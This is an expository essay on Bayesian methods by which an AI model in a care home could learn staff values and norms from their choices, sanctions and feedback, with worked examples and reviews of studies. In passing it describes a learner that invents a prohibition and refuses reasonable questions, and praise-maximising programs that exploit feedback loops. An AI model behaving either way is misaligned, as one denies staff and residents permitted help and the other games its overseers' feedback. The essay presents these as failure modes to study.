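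Suppose the assistant has learned that nurses at the home give residents' welfare an average weight of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1 from nurse to nurse. A new nurse's first few choices suggest a weight of 0.4, but with so little evidence the standard error is 0.2. Bayes' rule weights each figure by one over its squared uncertainty, which gives an estimate of 0.64. If more choices still suggest 0.4 and reduce the standard error to 0.05, the estimate falls to 0.46.

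Statisticians call this partial pooling. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), which fits a hierarchical model to people's altruistic choices, gives the usual reason for it, which is that pulling individual estimates towards the group mean reduces overfitting and so improves predictions about new choices. However, somebody with unusual values looks conventional until she has made many choices. And if the builder has grouped people badly, the estimates move towards an average that fits few members of each group.

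### A society of twenty agents

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the inference on a simulated society of 20 agents, split into two groups of ten, in which each agent had one relative. The learner watched agents decide whether to accept a loss to give somebody else a larger benefit, and which of two agents would receive a benefit. The stakes varied at random, so no two decisions were alike. Most of the decisions the learner saw came from its own kin and in-group, as they would for a child.

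The learner's estimates became more accurate as the number of observations rose from 500 to 1,000 and then 2,000. The learner quickly recovered the weights of its kin and its in-group but remained quite uncertain about the ten outsiders, whom it had seldom seen. It also quickly worked out who belonged to the wider cooperative community. It took longer to identify direct reciprocity and made more mistakes, because such relationships are sparse.

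The test favored the learner because the simulated agents chose by exactly the formula it assumed, and their values had stopped changing. The result shows that the learner can recover weights from scattered and lopsided evidence if the model is true of the people it observes, but it gives no evidence that the model is true of nurses.

### Copying the values of people one values

So far the learner knows what others care about and has no values of its own. To supply them, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add what they call meta-values, which are preferences about what kind of moral theory to hold. The first is external alignment. The learner picks the weights that maximise

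− Σ over people i [ aᵢ × Σ over principles (own weight − person i's weight)² ]

This penalises any distance between the learner's weights and other people's, and the penalty is larger for people the learner values more. If each aᵢ stays fixed, the best choice is an average of everyone's weights in which each person counts in proportion to aᵢ. Suppose the assistant values the manager at 1 and two nurses at 0.25 each. The manager gives residents' welfare a weight of 0.9, and both nurses give it 0.5. The assistant settles on a weight of about 0.77, which none of the three holds.

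In the full model the aᵢ also change, because they depend on the learner's own weights. A child who starts out attached only to her mother takes on her mother's concern for the in-group. She then values its other members, so she begins to absorb their weights too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave each of 20 learners an attachment to one caregiver. When the attachment was strong, the learner's weights nearly matched the caregiver's, and when it was weak, they were close to the group average.

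A second attachment, to a moral exemplar with impartial values, made the learners more impartial. An attachment to a demagogue would make them less impartial just as effectively. Anyone who builds an assistant that learns this way therefore makes a large moral decision, perhaps without noticing, when choosing whom it should value.

### Fitting principles to feelings

External alignment can only blend values that somebody already holds. For new ones the model needs its second meta-value, internal alignment, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues based on an account of moral consistency reasoning and compare to reflective equilibrium. Here the learner picks the weights that maximise

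− Σ over people i [ aᵢ − the sum of the new weights of the principles that cover person i ]²

The first term in the brackets is how much the learner actually cares about someone, including because of its attachments. The second is how much it should care according to its new principles alone. If the learner has no attachments, the two terms are equal and nothing changes.

A learner might hold three principles, weighted 0.6 on kin, 0.3 on in-group and 0.1 on all people. It knows three people: a relative who belongs to its in-group, another in-group member and an outsider. Each person counts for the total weight of the principles that cover them, so the relative counts for 1.0, the other in-group member for 0.4 and the outsider for 0.1.

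Then the learner becomes friends with the outsider, an attachment of strength 1. It now cares about the outsider at 1.1, while its principles still supply only 0.1. Its new weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, which keeps the relative at 1.0 whatever happens. That leaves two gaps to make as small as possible:

(0.4 − in-group weight − all-people weight)² + (1.1 − all-people weight)²

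Only the all-people weight can narrow the second gap. Once it passes 0.4, any weight on the in-group widens the first gap, so the in-group weight falls to 0. The best all-people weight is then 0.75, halfway between 0.4 and 1.1, which leaves 0.25 for kin.

If the friendship then ends and an outsider robs the learner, the attachment becomes −1. Based on these feelings, the learner values the outsider at 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The same procedure lowers the all-people weight to 0, the minimum, and moves 0.75 to the in-group.

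| | At the start | After the friendship | After the robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on kin | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weight on in-group | 0.30 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Weight on all people | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 |
| What the principles give the relative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| What they give the in-group member | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| What they give the outsider | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 |

Friendship with one outsider raised the standing of every outsider, and one robbery removed it. The sum of the squared gaps was 1 just after each event, and adjustment cut it to about 0.25 after the friendship and about 0.06 after the robbery. Internal alignment judges a learner only by its consistency, so the learner that became bigoted after the robbery did better than the one that made a friend. A builder who rewards an assistant for this kind of consistency is therefore not necessarily rewarding moral progress.

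Even the welcome change can go further than intended. If the learner repeats the procedure from its new weights while the friendship lasts, it eventually shifts all its weight to all people and stops valuing its relative more than anyone else, a result that some philosophers would endorse but most parents would reject.

The simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues follow the same pattern with all six principles, and the learner extends concern only as far as needed to explain a new attachment. Attachment to someone in the in-group shifts weight from kin to in-group. Attachment to an outsider who belongs to the cooperative community adds weight to indirect reciprocity. A learner who loves a "sinner", an outsider who does not cooperate, can explain this only by valuing all people. Hatred of any of these three people correspondingly shifts weight toward narrower principles.

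### What happens over generations

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also had the same learners teach later generations. Each generation watched the one before it, inferred its weights, aligned its own weights with them and was then watched by the next. The first generation cared mostly about kin and in-group. In every generation, some agents formed one new attachment beyond the one to their caregiver.

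When agents formed these attachments to others at random, the outcome depended sharply on how many agents formed one. When 5% did, values hardly changed. At 15%, the society shifted completely to impartial values, but only after many generations. At 25%, impartial values predominated after three generations. When agents instead became attached to those they often met, who were mostly members of their own group, impartial values took about ten generations to draw level with parochial ones, even at 25%. With internal alignment switched off, values changed little or not at all, however many attachments formed.

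An exemplar who influenced 75% of agents moved the society's values further than one who influenced 25%. The shift outlasted the exemplar, but it grew only if later generations kept learning from the exemplar, for example through stories.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also started a society with impartial values and let attachments form mainly within groups, and the society stayed impartial. They call this a moral ratchet. It holds because a learner who already values everyone finds nothing inconsistent in loving a neighbour. However, the simulation contained only positive attachments, and an event like the robbery in the example above would let concern narrow again. Whether a society's concern widens or narrows would then depend on how often its members befriend outsiders and how often they come to hate them, and the model takes both rates as inputs.

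### Alignment is a preference and not an inference

Bayes' rule does not require a learner to align with anybody. Two learners could watch the same choices and reach the same posterior about everyone's weights. Without violating the laws of probability, one could then copy the manager while the other resolved to be nothing like her.

External alignment can be read as inference if each person's weights are a noisy measurement of the right weights. The errors must be normal and independent, with variance proportional to 1/aᵢ, so that the people the learner values more make smaller errors. If the learner starts with no opinion, its most probable estimate of the right weights is then exactly the average that external alignment selects. This reading treats affection as a measure of moral reliability, which is doubtful for parents and more doubtful for charismatic leaders. But it suggests that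 the builder of an assistant could improve the method by replacing affection with an estimate of how reliable each person's moral views are, which the builder could then defend or correct openly.

### The Moral Machine and what followed

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) was the first large application to real choices and is now mainly of historical interest. It used the hierarchical inference without the alignment. Its data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, in sessions of 13 dilemmas. It replaced the six social principles with 18 features, such as being young, being a doctor or crossing against the light. The model also learned which weights tend to go together, so a respondent's concern for infants counted as evidence about her concern for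 pregnant women.

Kim and colleagues used 130,000 decisions from 10,000 respondents. In each test, the model learned from eight decisions per person, for between 4 and 128 people, and predicted each person's other five. They plot its accuracy as a curve and give no overall percentage. Accuracy rose as respondents were added, and the model was more accurate than versions that ignored individual differences and one that learned about each person in isolation. In data the model had not used, 1,727 American respondents took longer over the dilemmas in which it gave the two options similar probabilities.

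Later work has questioned both the bell curve and the weighted sum. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, refitted the model to data from a German virtual-reality driving study that 201 people completed. The refitted model predicted 82% of choices correctly, but Sivill doubts that people's values cluster around one group average. For example, if half the staff in a care home always put the resident first and half always put the family first, the average would not match any staff member's values.

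Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, compared the Bayesian model with a neural network on simulated respondents. The network predicted better when the true distribution was not normal, even though the Bayesian model was given the correct group mean and covariance. However, extra training on eight decisions by one person did not significantly improve the network's predictions about that person. An assistant that relied on the network would therefore lack the hierarchical model's ability to adapt to a particular resident from a handful of choices.

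Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) tested the weighted sum on 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. A model that added up a value for each character predicted 71.9% of the decisions. Adding penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally raised this to 75.6%. They then looked for dilemmas where a neural network disagreed with their model and added features to explain the disagreements. After four rounds, their model reached 76.8%, the same as the network. Predicting the majority's choice in every dilemma would score 80.4%, so a model without information about individual respondents could gain at most another 3.6 percentage points.

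Some of the added features were combinations that a simple sum cannot express. Respondents were lenient towards children who crossed illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. They also favored humans over animals less strongly when the humans were criminals. In a follow-up experiment, participants chose to save a criminal over a dog 11 to 28% less often than they chose to save other people over a dog. A learner that reproduces this pattern has accurately learned the participants' views, but a care home would not want its assistant to apply the same principle to unpopular residents.

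People may not decide by adding up weighted factors. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) builds on evidence that people deciding who should receive a kidney often simplify the information first. Some, for example, consider only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. Models that learn these simplifications before combining the results predicted kidney decisions at least as well as earlier models, and they describe more accurately how the person decided. That accuracy matters when the assistant meets a case unlike any in its data, because two models that made the same predictions on all the old cases can make different predictions on the new one.

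Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, object to using forced choices between two options as data. A person who must pick one option cannot report that her principles conflict, so a learner mistakes an arbitrary answer for a considered one. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided could considerably reduce the number of questions the learner needed. They also prove that some priorities cannot be inferred from answers to such comparisons. For instance, a manager may want the home to treat all families alike, but whether one disclosure serves that aim depends on what the home told the other families, which a question about a single case leaves out.

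One remedy is to ask people about the weights directly. In an experiment with 450 participants, *From Weights to Words* (2026) inferred weights from people's answers to moral dilemmas. In one condition, the program stated the three largest weights in plain sentences, and the participant affirmed or removed each one. The care home's manager could review the assistant's inferred weights in the same way. If frequent visitors ask more questions and so get more answers, the assistant may infer that staff give extra weight to relatives who visit often. The manager could then remove the sentence that states this weight.

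## Learning rules from behaviour and sanctions

The assistant can also learn rules by watching what staff make an effort to do, what they avoid and what they rebuke. It needs this evidence most about consent, because the colleagues' silence could not distinguish rule B from the candidate rule that staff may tell relatives anything.

### Detours and rebukes

Suppose a son telephones to ask how his mother slept. The nurse puts him on hold, walks to the far end of the building and asks the mother whether he may know. This takes time and brings the nurse no obvious benefit. Rule B would explain why she does it, but so would her character, since some nurses would ask first in any home.

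The assistant has to weigh both explanations together. Suppose it gives even odds to rule B and no rule, and thinks 30% of nurses like to ask first anyway. A nurse with either reason asks with probability 0.9, and a nurse with neither asks with probability 0.1. Under rule B, the chance of the walk is then 0.9. With no rule, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Seeing the walk therefore moves the assistant's odds on B from even to about 2.6 to 1.

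If a second nurse does the same, the probability of B rises to 0.88. If the first nurse does it again instead, the probability rises only to 0.76, because her character would explain both walks. The assistant learns more from seeing two nurses do it once each than from seeing one nurse do it twice, because a norm applies to all the staff.

Then a third nurse answers a daughter's question without asking anybody, and a colleague tells the nurse off. The assistant puts the probability of such a reprimand at 50% if B is the rule and 2% if there is no rule.

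| Event | Probability of rule B afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 |
| One nurse asks the resident first | 0.73 |
| A second nurse does the same | 0.88 |
| A third nurse answers without asking | 0.51 |
| A colleague rebukes her | 0.96 |

The breach and the rebuke together leave B more probable than it was before the breach. A rebuke is strong evidence because few people scold a colleague over personal taste, but it doesn't show which part of the behaviour was wrong. If the third nurse was standing at the front desk, the colleague may have objected to the visitors listening rather than to the missing consent. To tell which, the assistant would need to see whether a similar disclosure in a closed office also draws a rebuke.

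Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether people reason like this. Their 200 participants read two stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table and an onlooker may ask the diner to return it. In the other, somebody drops crumpled paper in the street. Some participants estimated how likely the norm was, what the characters wanted, and how they would act with or without the norm. Tan and Ong applied Bayes' rule to these estimates and compared the results with the judgements of other participants, who knew what the characters had done.

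Participants thought the norm less likely after a violation and more likely again after a rebuke, as in the table. Models that combined norms and desires correlated with participants' judgements at between 0.83 and 0.98, while a model with norms alone correlated at only 0.38 and 0.46. A model with desires alone did as well as one of the combined models on the tray story (0.94) but worse than all of them on the littering story (0.77), so the littering story is better evidence that people consider both. Many participants were nearly certain of the norm before anybody acted, so the study shows more clearly how people lose confidence in a norm than how they first learn it.

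### Earlier methods for identifying norms

Computer scientists came to the same two kinds of evidence separately. Some early programs learned only from sanctions. Others inferred the observed agents' goals and looked for situations the agents always avoided or always brought about. Learning from sanctions suits communities where people often break the rules, but it fails where almost everybody complies because there are few sanctions to see. The second method works in those compliant communities and fails when violations are common, since they leave no clear pattern of avoidance.

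*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2015) combines evidence from behaviour and sanctions. Its method computes the odds that a candidate norm exists against there being no norm, and a learner that used it began to comply after only a few observations. Alcaraz (2026) reviews this and some 30 other methods in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*.

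Alcaraz also compares watching with trial and error. An agent that only watches breaks no rules but may never discover a prohibition that everybody obeys, while one that experiments will discover it after several violations. In the care home, each violation could expose a resident's medical history, so the assistant should watch, and ask questions when watching is not enough.

The 2015 method could evaluate only the candidate norms on a list. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, replaced the list with a probabilistic grammar, like the toy grammar for exceptions above. Their program searches the norms that the grammar can generate by repeatedly changing a candidate and tending to keep changes that make it more probable. It identified norms effectively in a simulated task with a robot arm.

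### Norms in a world of apples

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (the Tan of Tan and Ong) built agents that learn dozens of norms at once and then follow them. The agents play a Markov game, in which they act step by step in a shared world, each for its own rewards. What happens next depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. The agents gather apples from orchards, where apples grow back faster when more of them remain and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has a marked territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

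The game becomes "norm-augmented" when each agent also has degrees of belief about which norms the others follow, and a cost for breaking them:

adjusted reward = own reward − Σ over norms [ P(norm) × cost of breaking it, if the action breaks it ]

An agent avoids an action in proportion to how sure it is that a norm forbids it. In practice, agents simplify this, either by obeying only the norms they are nearly certain of or by obeying a random sample of norms for a while.

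Every norm is a logical formula that sorts behaviour into compliance and violation, and the formulas come in two forms:

- A prohibition names a type of action and an effect that the action must not have. For example, an agent must not move onto a square that has apples on it and lies in somebody else's territory.
- An obligation names a condition that triggers it, a result to achieve and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must have cleaned it within 20 steps.

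Rule B is a prohibition in this sense. The home might also have an obligation, such as calling a resident's daughter within an hour of a fall.

To learn a norm, an agent works out how the others would plan if that norm held and compares this with what they do. It assumes that everybody shares one set of norms and knows them for certain. It applies Bayes' rule to each candidate norm separately. To find the likelihood of an action, it first calculates what each possible action would be worth if the norm held, then puts these values into the formula used for the nurse's choices in the previous section, with β set to 1.

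Suppose an agent can step onto either of two squares that are equally good for it, except that a candidate norm forbids one of them. If the norm doesn't hold, the agent chooses each square with probability 0.5. Breaking a prohibition carries a penalty of 1 in these experiments, equal to the value of an apple, so if the norm holds, the agent chooses the permitted square with probability 0.73. Each time the learner sees the agent choose that square, it multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.46. The learner gives each norm a starting probability of 0.05 and obeys it once that probability reaches 0.95, so it would need to see 16 such choices in a row before obeying the norm.

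Three agents can quickly make 16 choices under the prohibition if it always applies. They make far fewer under an obligation that applies to only one of them, and only when the river is dirty.

### What the learner got right and wrong

In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents followed at most five norms and were certain of them. The newcomer had 68 candidate norms, which a program had generated by combining features of the world. These included sensible rules about sharing apples and some odd ones, such as never moving while facing north. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan repeated each condition 13 times.

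Recall and precision summarise the results. Recall is the share of real norms that the newcomer accepted, and precision is the share of accepted norms that were real. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates based on the averages for the five-norm condition.

| Steps watched | Recall | Precision | Norms accepted | Of these, not real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 3 | 1 |
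| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 7 | 4 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 12 | 8 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 13 | 9 |

The newcomer learned most of the real norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits from rewards alone need millions. But it had considerable help, including a list that contained the real norms and a reasonably accurate model of how the world works. Planning also takes much more computation per step than those methods do.

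The false norms are the more serious result. Precision fell as the newcomer watched for longer, although more evidence should make a learner more discriminating. With only one real norm in force, final precision was 0.06.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan looked through the runs and found two causes. Because the learner updates each candidate norm separately, it often accepted several overlapping versions of the same norm, a problem discussed in a later section. It also mistook facts about the world for rules. The experienced agents always cleaned the river before it was more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw them move about when it was dirtier than that, and concluded that doing so was forbidden.

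The care-home assistant could easily make the second mistake. Staff might never discuss test results at breakfast because they are busy serving it. An assistant that read this as a prohibition would refuse to answer reasonable questions every morning. People not doing something is evidence of a rule against it only when they had a reason and an opportunity to do it, so the assistant's model of the staff must include what they are busy with.

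The newcomer also failed to learn one real norm, that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples. A farmer had to run after the cleaner to do this and often didn't succeed. The newcomer treated these failures as evidence against the duty, and after 300 steps its average confidence in it was only 0.4.

The size of this error depends on what the learner assumes about success. Suppose that staff reach the resident's daughter within the hour after four of ten falls. If staff had no duty to ring her, the assistant would expect them to reach her in that time after 20% of falls. If it assumes that staff with a duty succeed 90% of the time, this record is evidence against the duty by about 640 to 1. If it assumes that they succeed half the time, because the night shift is short-staffed, the same record favours the duty by 2.3 to 1. The assistant can do better still by recording attempts, because a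 nurse who rings three times and gets no answer has shown that she thinks she ought to ring.

When all five norms were active, the group gathered more apples and fewer orchards dried up. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the cleaning duties. The prohibitions on picking where apples were sparse had limited effect, perhaps because they also kept agents from eating.

### Norms without teachers

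A second experiment had six agents, two for each role, and replaced each one that died with a newborn that had almost no belief in any norm. Three experienced agents supplied the norms at the start. The group passed on a prohibition against overpicking even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations disappeared, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them, although a newcomer in the first experiment had learned most of them in 300 steps.

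A newborn can learn a general prohibition from five agents, because everybody obeys it, but it can learn a duty that belongs to one role only from its "parent". Every ten steps, the agents also picked a new sample of norms to follow, so an agent on its way to clean the river would often abandon the job halfway, leaving its child even less to learn from. A care home with high staff turnover could lose its duties in the same way while keeping its prohibitions, and an assistant that learned only by watching would lose the duties too.

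A third experiment had no experienced agents. Three learners started with little belief in any norm, tried some out at random and took one another's trials as evidence. They came to agree on a shared set of norms, some of which were useful. In 8 of the 13 runs, they learned that egalitarians should clean a river that is more than 30% dirty. But also in 8 runs they learned not to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, and in 6 runs not to move while facing east.

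Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the useless norms largely to the agents' built-in reluctance to break any norm they believe in. The shared-norms assumption also contributes. An agent that follows a rule just to try it out looks to the others like one that knows the rule. They may then follow it too, which the first agent can mistake for confirmation of its guess. If the care home installs several assistants, none of them should treat another's behaviour as independent evidence about what the staff accept.

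These experiments did not include punishment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a sanction would both give evidence that a norm exists and give agents a motive to obey it, and that their framework could vary these two effects separately.

Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, adapted the method to medicine and tried to keep out the useless norms. They took two protocols from the records of a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don. One requires doctors to use three particular diagnostic tests, and the other requires chief and assistant doctors to attend teaching sessions at fixed intervals. Simulated doctors had to pick these out from control norms, six at a time from a pool of 30. Every 100 steps, they tried out the norms they believed in and adjusted their beliefs according to the results, which the paper calls "practice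 verification". After 5,000 steps, 20 agents gave the two protocols average probabilities of 0.87 and 0.80, the highest of all the norms.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the simulation rewarded agents for following the two protocols and penalised them for breaking either one, so they could learn the protocols directly through practice. The clinic's records helped define the tests and roles, but the agents learned from the behaviour of other simulated doctors. A learner in a real clinic would have no such reward and could not break a protocol on patients to see what happened.

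### Language models as newcomers

Large language models can propose a norm in words, so they don't need a list of 68 candidates. Li and colleagues used NormGym to test whether the models can also find the right norm. A newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café or a post office, with five to nine other agents. It has two errands, for example ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community's hidden norm belongs to one of four families: where agents may go, how or when they may move, how they queue, and who gets which door or seat. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross for one step, which the others can see.

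The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, and at each step it records what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. Its belief is then frozen, and it faces new episodes in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success means completing both errands without any violations.

| Newcomer | Joint success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
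| Best of four small open models | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |

The errands were easy, and Opus 5 completed 95.7% of them. It also did nearly as well in places it had not seen before (51.3%), so it had learned more than a set of safe routes. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 44.0% to 90.7% when told the norm, so most of the difficulty was in working out the norm rather than following it.

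People reached 88%, counting only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty participants each attempted two norms from a set of 25, or about four attempts per norm. Li and colleagues counted the best to show that the puzzles are solvable, so we can't use the figure to estimate how far a typical person would outperform Opus 5.

The models' beliefs improved most after they themselves got a red cross for breaking the norm, less after somebody else got one, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most human participants reported learning from others, or from both others and their own mistakes. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking the norm and getting crosses.

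In one episode GPT-5.6 Sol decided at step 40 that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. By step 96 it had seen other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without getting a cross. It gave up the belief only when it got a cross itself. A Bayesian learner would have dropped it much sooner. Even if it thought the community punished just one breach in 20, 173 unpunished breaches would count against the rule by about 7,000 to 1.

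The design of the test may explain part of this. The model's context kept a permanent record of violations but only the last ten steps of everything else, so most of the 173 moves were no longer visible. But about 30 would still have been there at any moment. Assuming that one breach in 20 is punished, even those 30 favour abandoning the rule by more than 4 to 1. In NormGym the community punishes every breach, so a learner that had noticed this would need only one such move to abandon the rule.

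Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some norms and tested it on different norms from the same family. The best version's score rose only from 0% to 13.7%, and it still barely revised its beliefs after observing other agents. A larger model might gain more.

For the care home, these results strengthen the case for having a language model propose rules and an ordinary program score them. The program can count every compliant and non-compliant act, including the uneventful ones that a language model tends to ignore. The language model then receives the most probable rule in words, the condition in which GPT-5.6 Sol did well. But the count depends on accurate descriptions of what staff did, and real staff do not punish every breach immediately with a signal as clear as a red cross.

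### Telling a norm from a habit

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, studied a less obvious sanction. In their community, language-model agents answer hard exam questions and improve their answers by reading one another's reasoning. A newcomer can read the others' reasoning only if its own messages follow a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol or writing "drendal" instead of "and". Otherwise the others reply "No response." without saying why. The study used 48 such norms.

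A newcomer that only remembered its last ten debates almost never learned the norm, even when it ran on a frontier model. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that edits the newcomer's messages before it sends them, and tried four designs. The most successful on average rewrote each message to resemble the community's past messages, without stating a rule, and followed the norm about 61% of the time. Another design, which wrote the rule down and then applied it, followed the norm between 6% and 63% of the time, depending on the language model. Despite its higher average, the rewriting design would give the care home's manager no rule to read or correct.

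The newcomers also copied behaviour that nobody enforced. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the community harmless quirks, and the better a newcomer followed the real norm, the more quirks it picked up. One newcomer described the norm as the required symbol plus three quirks, all with equal standing. Newcomers designed to attend to sanctions copied fewer quirks but still copied some. When the quirks were burdensome, such as opening every message with a sonnet under a 200-word limit, newcomers kept copying them, and both their answers and their compliance suffered. Young children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when copying is burdensome.

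NormGym gives a more favourable result on this point. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score stayed at 100% on six of the eight. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger than the models used in Wynn and colleagues' editing components, and NormGym marks offenders with a red cross, which is much easier to interpret than a refusal to talk. The test also used only norms that the model already found easy.

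A norm differs from a habit in what happens when someone doesn't follow it. Suppose one nurse always closes the office door before she telephones a relative. The assistant could watch her for a year without learning whether the home requires this. If colleagues would object to an open door half the time under a rule, and never if closing it were only a habit, then five calls with the door open and no objection favour a habit over a rule by 32 to 1.

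## Weighing moral feedback from people who may be wrong

Staff can also praise the assistant, correct it or tell it what the rule is. A remark like "You shouldn't have told her that" seems easier to interpret than a closed door or a silent colleague, but the speaker may be mistaken, may prefer one rule for her own convenience, or may be annoyed. To update on the remark using Bayes' theorem, the assistant has to estimate how likely this speaker would be to make it if each candidate rule were correct.

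### Praise as a message

Suppose the manager says "good" whenever the assistant asks a resident before answering a relative. An assistant that tries to maximize praise will find reasons to ask the same resident six times a day, while one that treats the praise as information about what is correct will ask once and then deal with the relative's call.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which of these learners people have in mind when they teach. In one experiment, 39 participants trained cartoon dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. They watched 24 moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale that ran from an electric shock to dog treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback with a loop that a treat-seeking dog could exploit. The dog could walk back and forth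 along the path, or leave through the garden and return, and gain more than it lost without ever going indoors.

In a later experiment, 180 participants trained learning programs over ten simulated days. Participants could teach the whole task to programs that interpreted feedback as a message. Programs that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but kept collecting treats there and did not reliably go into the house. Participants did not cut the rewards these programs were exploiting in response.

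The programs that read feedback as a message apply Bayes' rule to the behaviour the teacher wants:

P(wanted behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(wanted behaviour) × Π P(feedback on each action | wanted behaviour)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and Π means "multiply over all the actions". The last term is a model of the teacher, and teachers differ. Fifteen of the 39 participants mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. "Good" from the first group means the action was right, but from the second group it means only that the action was allowed. If the manager teaches like the second group, her "good" after the assistant refuses to discuss a fall does not show that refusing was required.

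Silence is ambiguous for the same reason. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed learning algorithms that account for the trainer's strategy, including what she means by giving no feedback. Suppose one manager comments on 70% of mistakes and 5% of correct actions. Her silence is about three times as likely after a correct action as after a mistake (0.95 to 0.30). Another manager praises 70% of correct actions and mentions 5% of mistakes, so her silence is about three times as likely after a mistake. An assistant that thinks the two styles equally likely learns nothing from silence until it has worked out which manager it has.

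People also act differently when they are teaching, as Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in *Showing versus doing*. A nurse who knows that the assistant is watching may make a point of asking a resident's permission for something trivial. This is good evidence of the rule she wants to teach, but the assistant can infer little from it about how often staff follow that rule.

A builder's corrections can be effective without a penalty attached to each one. In experiments reported in *Punishment*, people expected a punishment that carried a message but took nothing from the offender to work as well as one that imposed a loss.

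### Three nurses who agree

The assistant now asks three nurses about consent, and all three endorse rule B. Each nurse is right 80% of the time, whichever rule the home has. An endorsement therefore has a probability of 0.8 if B is the rule and 0.2 if it is not, a ratio of 4 to 1. If the nurses reached their views independently, the ratios multiply, and even odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 in favor of B. If the second and third nurses only repeat the first, they would have endorsed B whether or not she was right, so their reports add no evidence and the odds are 4 to 1.

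Fränken gives the example of two colleagues who both recommend a coffee shop, though one has only heard about it from the other. That colleague's recommendation adds practically nothing to the first.

Usually the assistant will not know whether the nurses have conferred. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that everybody after the first nurse simply repeated her. For three nurses, the ratio is then

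(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8³) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³) ≈ 20

| Nurses who all endorse B | Odds on B if certainly independent | Odds on B with a 10% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 10 | about a million to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | about a trillion to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |

Even a small suspicion that the nurses copied one another makes their agreement much weaker evidence for B, and beyond a handful of nurses, each additional one who agrees weakens the case further. If twenty people judge independently and each is wrong a fifth of the time, about four should dissent. If none do, they most likely all got their view from one person. In this simple model, a single dissenter would make the other nineteen far more convincing, because she would show that the group had not all copied.

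It's unclear how well people make this adjustment. Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, compared people with a Bayesian model of the problem. Adults took account of the quality of a majority's information, according to *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, which extended the work to preschool children. But in four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a false consensus as in a true one drawn from independent primary sources. So a nurse who tells the assistant that everybody agrees may not have considered where everybody got the idea. The assistant should ask each nurse how she knows, and record the answer.

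The 80% also holds only if a nurse is equally good at recognising either rule, which may be false if she has a stake in the answer. Suppose a nurse dislikes telephone calls and rule A would spare her many of them, so she endorses A 90% of the time when A is the rule and 60% of the time when B is. Her endorsement of A then favours A by only 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 1. If she endorses B, against her own convenience, this favours B by 0.4 to 0.1, or 4 to 1.

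### Learning whom to trust

So far the assistant has known how reliable each nurse is. If it doesn't, it can infer a nurse's reliability and the rule together by giving a probability to every combination of the two. Suppose a new nurse is equally likely to be careful (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right 50% of the time), and she endorses B. How her endorsement changes the assistant's beliefs depends on what it believed beforehand.

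| Probability of B before she speaks | Probability of B afterwards | Probability that she is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
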